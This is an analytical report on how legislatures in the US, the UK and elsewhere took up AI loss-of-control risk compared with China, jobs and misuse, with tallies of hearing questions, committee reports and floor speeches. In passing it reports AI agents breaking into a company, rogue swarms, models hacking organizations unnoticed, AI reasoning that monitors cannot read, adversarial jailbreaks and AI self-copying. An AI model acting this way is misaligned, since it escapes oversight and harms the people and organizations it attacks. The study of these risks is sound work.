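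Bernie Sanders announced a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the scheduled speakers were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. The three were to share one hour, and nobody from an AI company was on the program. Closed sessions produce no transcript, so any count of senators' questions will miss those asked there. It will also miss questions from the dozens of meetings that OpenAI said it had held with members of both parties in the weeks before the end of September.

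The alarm didn't produce agreement. According to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026), OpenAI backed the Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. Johnson talked about a "partnership" with the companies.

The incident also began to call into question which committees should oversee AI. House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won control of the chamber in November. LaCasse notes that a likely obstacle is Democrats on the committees that already oversee parts of AI, who may not want a rival.

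### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley, who had chaired the chatbot hearing in a Judiciary subcommittee a year earlier, held this one on 30 September in his Homeland Security subcommittee. The White House had hosted the heads of the leading AI companies the day before. Several of them signed safety commitments that President Donald Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call.

Three of the five witnesses worked on the risk in the title: Painter, Kokotajlo and Marius Hobbhahn, whose company, Apollo Research, tests models for deception. The other two were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial machinery from hackers. OpenAI, whose chief executive had declined to come, said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

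Journalists quoted a few lines from each senator and mixed remarks with questions, so their accounts show which subjects the senators brought up but cannot be used to count how many senators asked about each one.

| Senator | Subjects reported | Reported as a question to a witness? |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (R-Missouri), chair | Liability for attacks by AI agents | Unclear |
| Andy Kim (D-New Jersey), ranking member | Unreported incidents; weakness of voluntary promises | No |
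| Gary Peters (D-Michigan) | Losing ground to China by slowing down | No |
| Joni Ernst (R-Iowa) | Falling behind China; police and military uses | No |
| Rick Scott (R-Florida) | Staying competitive with China | No |
| Ruben Gallego (D-Arizona) | Whether China would tolerate rogue agents; AI messages that people can't read | Yes, the second |
| Ashley Moody (R-Florida) | Fraud; children; transparency; incident reporting | Yes, the last two |
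| Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) | A bill for federal testing of advanced AI | No |

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley said he was unsure AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply worried about attacks by agents. Hawley treated AI agents as products, arguing that if a recklessly made one crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, its maker should be responsible. He scorned executives who announced that their product was out of control and then asked for an antitrust exemption.

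Ohm said the law already offers some routes to liability, such as negligence suits and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Criminal law fits badly, because hacking statutes usually require proof of intent and were written with human hackers in mind. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain serious harms even if nobody can prove carelessness. A bill Hawley planned with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

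Kim worried that nobody knew how many incidents there had been, since many may never become public. Kokotajlo supported this concern, testifying that METR had investigated only one of several rogue swarms and had six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. Kim also thought that more of his colleagues had come to see voluntary commitments as inadequate.

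After Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo described companies handing AI research over to AI systems with less and less human supervision, the discussion turned to China, much as it had at the House hearing in 2025. Peters said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because a slowdown would put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Ernst was firmer, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Scott repeatedly said the Chinese Communist Party was out to destroy the American way of life.

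Gallego pointed out that China severely restricts the internet and social media, and asked why it would let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy it controls so closely. None of the members who had raised loss of control at the China committee's hearing had made this argument. It matters because the race with China had been the standard reply to proposals to slow down, and that reply is much weaker if Beijing has its own reasons to keep AI under control. However, Gallego offered no evidence about Chinese AI policy, and a government that censors its citizens thoroughly could still be careless about how its laboratories develop AI.

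Gallego then asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," said Hobbhahn. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they couldn't fully follow. When Gallego asked how anyone could monitor such a system, Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet. He said people could train other models to translate, but that seemed brittle.

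In the published accounts, only Gallego plainly asked a witness whether people can still oversee AI. Gallego asked about a particular means of control and learned that it was failing. The China committee's members had mostly asked witnesses to confirm that the danger existed.

The older subjects still came up. Four of the eight senators talked about China, and Moody brought up fraud and harm to children. Gaudette's main example was a case of misuse, according to Liu. Somebody had used AI to look for a way into the control network of a Mexican water utility, and the AI tried thousands of passwords without success. The bill that Blumenthal promoted would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for "adverse AI incidents", a term that covers loss of control but also damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market.

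A proper tally could therefore show that competition with China came up as often as loss of control, or more often, at a hearing named for rogue AI. The title and the panel still changed what senators had to respond to. In 2025 senators could talk about the race with China without mentioning the risk of losing control of AI, but at this hearing Peters and Ernst had to defend the race against witnesses who had just described the break-in.

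### Warnings without an incident

The press was covering AI's dangers well before 2026. In March 2023 the open letter calling for a six-month pause became international news. Hinton left Google at the start of May and spent the following weeks telling reporters about the risks. On 30 May Altman, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If news coverage alone were enough to prompt questions about loss of control, members should have asked them that spring and summer.

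News coverage and incidents mostly did not lead legislators to ask about loss of control. *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*, a Pirate Wires article, reports that nearly everyone at a Senate Armed Services hearing on military AI that spring thought the open letter unwise. No one asked about loss of control at Altman's first hearing, two weeks after Hinton's departure. At the House Science Committee in June, three weeks after the extinction statement, the closest question was one from Rich McCormick that mentioned *Terminator*. The July Senate hearing contained so much about extinction that *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI* reproduces long stretches of it instead of selected quotations. But the witnesses had been chosen for their views, and only the chairman asked about the risk.

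Little legislation followed. A bipartisan Senate group organized by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, recommended in a 2024 report that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years, including on safeguards. Congress did little with the report, according to the Associated Press.

Hinton and Coxon each left a leading AI company and warned the public that the technology was dangerous. Hinton was far more famous, but his resignation did not lead any senator to ask Altman whether people could lose control of AI. Coxon's resignation reportedly motivated a bill by the Senate majority leader. Coxon spoke two months after agents had broken into a real company, which probably made a similar warning more believable.

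Questions about loss of control may instead have become more common as time passed. By 2026 AI systems could do far more, hundreds of millions of people used them, and members had heard three years of testimony. The number of members asking such questions did rise gradually, from none of 13 senators in May 2023 to three of 14 House members in June 2025. Two of those three referred to laboratory tests, which are stronger evidence than a forecast and weaker than a break-in. But the numbers are very small. If the three questioners had been distributed at random among the 27 members at the two hearings, all three would have been at the later one about 12 percent of the time. The hearings also had different committees and witnesses, which could explain some of the difference.

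Members of Congress also could not ask about incidents they had not heard of. Anthropic's models had hacked other organizations months before the company noticed, and OpenAI had apparently had related incidents before July. Even the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed itself, led at first only to a bill, a request for a briefing and a letter from House Democrats. The Senate's inquiries began about two months later, after reporters had published more details and Coxon had resigned. The summer recess may explain some of that delay, since few committees meet in August.

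After the incident, news coverage alone seems to have been enough to get members talking again. On 24 November 2026, in a week with no new breakout, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared their strongest models could not be released safely. By the next day four senators had demanded action, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until the following year. Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted independent examiners inside the companies.

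All four were Democrats or, like Sanders, caucused with them, and they were making public statements, which take less work than preparing questions for a witness. The speed of their response is as consistent with position-taking as with alarm. It is also a reason for caution in using press statements to measure what members ask in hearings, because the statements follow the news far more closely than the questions do.

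Uncertain dates can also blur a before-and-after comparison. At a Senate Commerce hearing on telecommunications networks, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that federal agencies and national laboratories must lead the testing of advanced AI models, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The heading of the committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026) dates the session to 30 July, which would make it one of the first hearings after the incident, but the file's name points to 30 June, before the incident. The hearing can't be counted as before or after the incident until the date is settled.

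Hearings by the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee allow a cleaner comparison because the jurisdiction is the same. The subcommittee held a hearing on advanced models and agents on 4 June 2026, about a month before the incident, and has scheduled another, titled *Not If, But When*, for 10 December. The June witnesses came from Google, an industry association for AI developers, a software security company and a digital rights group. The witnesses listed for December come from two cybersecurity companies, an association for the security of industrial systems, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Neither panel includes METR or Apollo Research.

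If more members ask in December whether people can stop an AI agent, their committee's subjects can't explain the increase, and the witnesses are unlikely to. The remaining explanations would be news coverage, the incident, and the midterm elections held in between. If members ask mainly about hackers and power plants, as the December panel invites them to, September's attention to loss of control will look more like Hawley's doing than a change in Congress.

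## Legislatures outside the US Congress

Most members of Congress who questioned witnesses about AI expected to face voters again, so their hearings can't show what legislators would ask if votes didn't matter. The UK's House of Lords offers a better test because its members, most of whom are appointed, don't face election. If members of Congress neglected loss of control because it wins few votes, we would expect the Lords to have asked about it more.

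### The Lords question Stuart Russell

In 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, testified on 19 September, eight weeks after appearing before Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee, and made some of the same proposals. The two hearings show how elected and unelected legislators responded to the same warning.

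Three other witnesses joined Russell: Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells language models; Lyric Jain, who ran Logically, a firm that counters disinformation; and Chris Anley of the cybersecurity firm NCC Group. The transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), shows that nine members attended and five asked questions. The table gives the member tally.

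| Member | Risk categories | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baroness Stowell, chair | Loss of control | Whether to create a national AI body |
| Baroness Harding | None | The most immediate risks; AI in important decisions; proof of safety before release |
| Lord Young | None | "Unknown unknowns"; risk assessment |
| Baroness Healy | Privacy | Whether government and industry understand the risks; early warning signs |
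| Baroness Featherstone | None | What government should do, and how fast; the effect on innovation |

Stowell raised the largest danger first, asking Blunsom whether language models posed a limited risk or an existential one, meaning a risk of human extinction. Blunsom chose "limited" and saw no danger from them on the scale of nuclear proliferation or climate change. Russell did not completely disagree, but he called language models a piece of the puzzle. He thought the biggest missing piece was the ability to make long-term plans in the real world, which a machine would probably need to overcome human resistance. Some of his colleagues believed people might have as little as five years to decide what to do.

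Stowell then asked whether long-term planning was what made existential risk concrete, because members found it hard "to get a hand around it". This question places her in the loss-of-control category. Her first question alone would not, since it could also have covered people using AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose. Russell replied that a system might pursue its objective in ways that were terrible for people, for example by consuming all the oxygen in the atmosphere. He added that AI systems talking with hundreds of millions of people might slowly turn China and the West against each other until a nuclear war began.

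Lord Griffiths said, "It frightened the life out of me," but did not ask a question then or later in the session. Stowell asked Russell about other missing pieces of the puzzle, then moved on, saying the committee would otherwise never get through all the specifics. Harding asked the witnesses to return to "the more immediate risks" of the next one to three years.

Griffiths's silence probably reflects the committee's procedure more than his priorities. Unlike US senators, members of this committee seem to have divided the subjects among themselves beforehand. Harding once apologized for moving on to "my colleague's next question". A peer's question is therefore better evidence of what the committee planned to cover than of what that peer feared most.

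Harding's questions also led Russell back to the subject of control. He told her that researchers could get around a model's safety training by adding a string of nonsense to a question, or by showing the model a picture of the Eiffel Tower with invisible changes. When she asked what this implied, he said that AI developers should have to prove their systems safe, as nuclear companies do. He doubted that any developer could guarantee that its model would not copy itself. Harding compared the requirement to prove safety to the approval of medicines. She was asking how to regulate unsafe products in general, so this report does not count her questions under loss of control.

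Featherstone got the most specific answer when she asked Russell for examples of behavior the law should forbid. He listed AI systems copying themselves, breaking into other computers, disclosing national secrets and advising terrorists on biological weapons. He wanted any system that did one of these things after release to be recalled immediately. Featherstone then asked whether developers should bear the responsibility.

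No member is counted under elections and deepfakes, though disinformation took up much of the session. Harding and Healy both mentioned misinformation as Jain's specialty, then asked him open questions about risk. He answered at length, describing false messages that could tell people their polling place had moved or the election had been cancelled. If both questions were counted under elections, that category would have two members and loss of control would have one. Healy's place under privacy is also debatable, because she asked about patients' records and decisions about medicines together.

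One of the five Lords questioners asked about loss of control, as did one of the four senators in July. In both cases it was the chair. These numbers are tiny, but they don't suggest that unelected legislators gave more weight to Russell's warning.

### What the Lords committee concluded

The inquiry's opening session, a week earlier, had a similar balance. Ian Hogarth, who led the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, told members that yearly investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had grown from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade. The transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September, lists 11 numbered main questions. In the first ten, members asked about misinformation, copyright, European research funding, the taskforce's budget and whether anyone should be able to download powerful models, but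 not about whether people could keep control of such models.

Harding was troubled that the taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth replied that the board was incomplete and that he had put national security first because delay there could have serious consequences.

The remit and timetable of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee explain some of these choices. The committee covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries, and it decided to look only three years ahead for this inquiry. In its final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), it listed loss of control as one way AI could cause harm. But it called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and warned ministers not to let them distract from more immediate priorities. The committee thought it almost certain that no such risk would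 materialize within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten.

Members took catastrophic risk more seriously. The term comes from the government's risk register, where it means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. They considered such an event unlikely within three years but did not rule it out. One of their scenarios involved AI agents that could move around the internet semi-autonomously, carry out sophisticated hacks and improve themselves. The committee cited research suggesting that such capabilities did not yet exist.

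The Hugging Face break-in came 29 months after the committee published that assessment. It was far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and nobody has reported that the agents improved themselves. But the agents had acquired one of the skills in the scenario within the committee's three-year period.

The committee also worried that such a catastrophe would come without warning. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November 2023 that there were no agreed warning signs for the most serious AI risks. Healy had asked Jain about warning signs in September. The committee recommended that the government's new AI Safety Institute publish a set of indicators as an immediate priority. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and thought it naive to rely on a few companies' voluntary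 promises. Senator Andy Kim made the same objection at the "Rogue AI" hearing in 2026.

A count of questions about loss of control therefore understates how much the committee cared about extreme harm. It also leaves out a political reason for the members' priorities. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government had already taken up AI safety, with the taskforce and an international summit in November 2023. The committee complained that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", and pressed it to do more about copyright and economic opportunity. The members' job is to scrutinize ministers, so they had good reason to ask about what ministers were neglecting, which in 2023 was copyright more than extinction.

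### The elected committee in the Commons

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began an inquiry into AI in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), published on 31 August, set out twelve challenges for policymakers. One was the existential challenge, which Cozier (2023) put in the headline of *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI*.

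The elected committee included the danger among its main concerns, while the unelected one called the concern exaggerated, which is the opposite of what the electoral explanation predicts. Subject matter more likely explains the difference, since a science committee can take up speculative technology more easily than a committee responsible for media and the creative industries.

The contrast is weaker than the list of challenges suggests. The IPKat's *UK Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Report on AI* (2023) quotes the Commons committee warning readers not to see AI as "a form of magic". The committee also rejected the idea that AI creates sentient machines that can improve themselves and make independent decisions. It described AI as a tool that people instruct and whose output they use, which leaves little room for loss of control. The word "existential" can also cover misuse,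 so readers cannot tell from it which danger the members had in mind.

The committee returned to the twelve challenges in its final report on 28 May 2024, less than six weeks before the general election. It addressed its recommendations to whoever was in government after the vote, according to *Governing the ungovernable* (2024), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Keeping existential risk on the list so close to an election is only weak evidence that members did not find the subject embarrassing. An item on a list of twelve is much less politically risky than a question on camera that opponents can mock, and the report does not show which members wanted the item there.

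### AI committees in US states

State legislators also face voters, but their AI committees do different work from those in Congress. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up a committee to study AI, and that 18 of these had published a report. The reports are 5 to 100 pages long, and the earliest is Vermont's, from 2020.

The researchers recorded every risk that a state report mentioned, however briefly, and matched it to a subdomain of MIT's risk repository. One researcher did the matching and consulted the others as needed. The team then compared the share of state reports that mentioned each risk with the share of the repository's 65 research documents that did. The table gives nine of these comparisons.

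| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 50% | 51% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| People losing agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
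| AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes | 0% | 48% |

There are only 18 reports, so each one accounts for more than 5 percentage points. Three reports mentioned cyberattacks or weapons, and one mentioned the loss of human agency. The researchers give 13 percent for cyberattacks in their text, but no number of reports out of 18 comes to 13 percent, so the 16 percent in their table is almost certainly correct.

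Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Migineishvili and colleagues flagged a difference when its standardized residual, a measure of how far a count lies from the expected one, was above 1.28 or below −1.28. They describe this as 90 percent confidence, but in a test that looks for gaps in both directions, about one comparison in five would cross that threshold by chance. They compared more than 20 risks, so a few of their flags could be false. The gap between 0 and 48 percent is far too wide to be due to chance.

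The comparison also favors the research documents, as the researchers acknowledge, because those documents were written to catalog AI's risks, whereas many committees mentioned risks in passing. That would explain lower figures for the committees on every risk. It doesn't explain why the committees mentioned discrimination, disinformation and jobs about as often as the research documents did but never mentioned AI with goals of its own.

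The committees' assignments are a better explanation for which risks they discussed. Ten of the 18 committees wanted to improve government services, and 11 wanted economic growth. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed AI's benefits and its risks in nine areas, such as health and education. For government services, the benefits scored 30 of 36 possible points and the risks 21. No committee mentioned a risk for agriculture. People deciding whether a state agency should use a chatbot will naturally think of biased decisions and leaked records before they think of a system that resists correction.

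South Dakota's legislators assigned both AI and minors' internet access to one committee, but the MIT categories cannot show how often the committees discussed harm to children.

The choice of outside experts may also have influenced which risks legislators asked about, as it may have in the Senate. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. But loss of control came up in the Senate's hearings even though industry witnesses testified there.

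Not all of these committees were made up of legislators. Wisconsin's was a governor's task force, and a governor's executive order led to California's report. These officials do not run for office on their committee work, yet they too left out the risk of AI with its own goals.

### Floor speeches in 33 parliaments

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, the political scientists Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States. Where a parliament has two chambers, they used only the lower one, so the collection excludes the House of Lords and the US Senate.

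A search in many languages for terms related to AI and automation returned 19,411 speeches. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified 5,317 of them as linking the technology to work. The model was given the text of each speech but not the speaker's party. Its labels matched a person's on 97.8 percent of 538 speeches, and on 85.8 percent of another 190 chosen because they were hard to classify.

The share of floor speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. Over the same period, the share of those AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches about both AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all floor speeches, from about 0.19 to 0.57 percent, and accounted for about 60 percent of the growth in AI speeches.

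The share of speeches about AI but unrelated to work also rose, from about 0.87 to 1.13 percent. Any speeches on loss of control would mostly be in this group, but Chueri and Törnberg did not sort it by subject. Their data end three months before the Hugging Face incident.

Floor speeches differ from hearing questions because members address colleagues and the public, with no witness there to answer. In many parliaments, party leaders have a large say in who speaks, and the speech usually concerns a bill or motion already under debate. The figures therefore show that jobs became a more common subject in legislators' speeches about AI, but not that committees asked more questions about jobs.

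When members spoke of AI as a threat to workers, 53 percent of the material was about lost jobs and income. Another 20 percent was about "workplace control", which means employers using software to supervise staff. Speakers who wanted restrictions asked most often for protection of copyright, the media and creative work, a subject that also drew questions in the Senate and the Lords.

Views of AI differed greatly by party. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work, while 80 to 86 percent of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Some speeches described it as both. Parties in government were somewhat more positive than those in opposition.

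Speakers in the United States and Canada leaned strongly toward describing AI as an opportunity, while those in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were more worried. In a 2025 speech, a member of Canada's governing Liberal Party linked public investment in AI to well-paid future jobs. A member of the left-wing New Democratic Party argued that AI could replace workers and called for employment insurance and income support. Across all 33 parliaments, compensation for workers made up only 2.3 percent of the responses speakers proposed, compared with 55.2 percent for adoption and investment.

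### What these comparisons do to the electoral explanation

The Lords comparison is the strongest evidence against the explanation that senators avoided loss of control mainly out of electoral caution. If that were so, peers, who do not face elections, should have asked about it more, but they did not. However, peers have party loyalties and reputations to protect, and may fear ridicule as much as senators do. The comparison also rests on one fully tallied session out of at least 13 in the inquiry. It shows that legislators can neglect the subject without electoral pressure, but such pressure may still explain why members of Congress neglected it.

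Elected members of the Commons committee included existential risk in their list of AI risks, and were still returning to that list weeks before an election. This is somewhat easier to explain by the committee's scientific remit than by a wish to win votes.

The state reports are consistent with the electoral explanation but provide little evidence for it. Elected state legislators ignored the risk of AI with its own goals, as the explanation predicts, but so did task forces that answered to governors. The committees' practical assignments can explain both omissions.

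The parliamentary speeches support one part of the explanation, that legislators talk about jobs because jobs affect voters directly. Legislators in many countries talked increasingly about AI and work. The radical right fits this explanation less well, because earlier research linked workers' exposure to automation with support for these parties, yet their speakers mostly presented AI as an opportunity. They did not simply repeat their voters' fears, which the radical left came closer to expressing.

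Chueri and Törnberg think parties discuss AI in terms they already use, which for the radical right are national strength and the danger of falling behind. This fits Mayhew's view that politicians are cautious about taking new positions. If so, elections affect which AI risks legislators raise mainly by rewarding them for raising subjects they are already known for. Before 2026, few politicians anywhere were known for raising loss of control.
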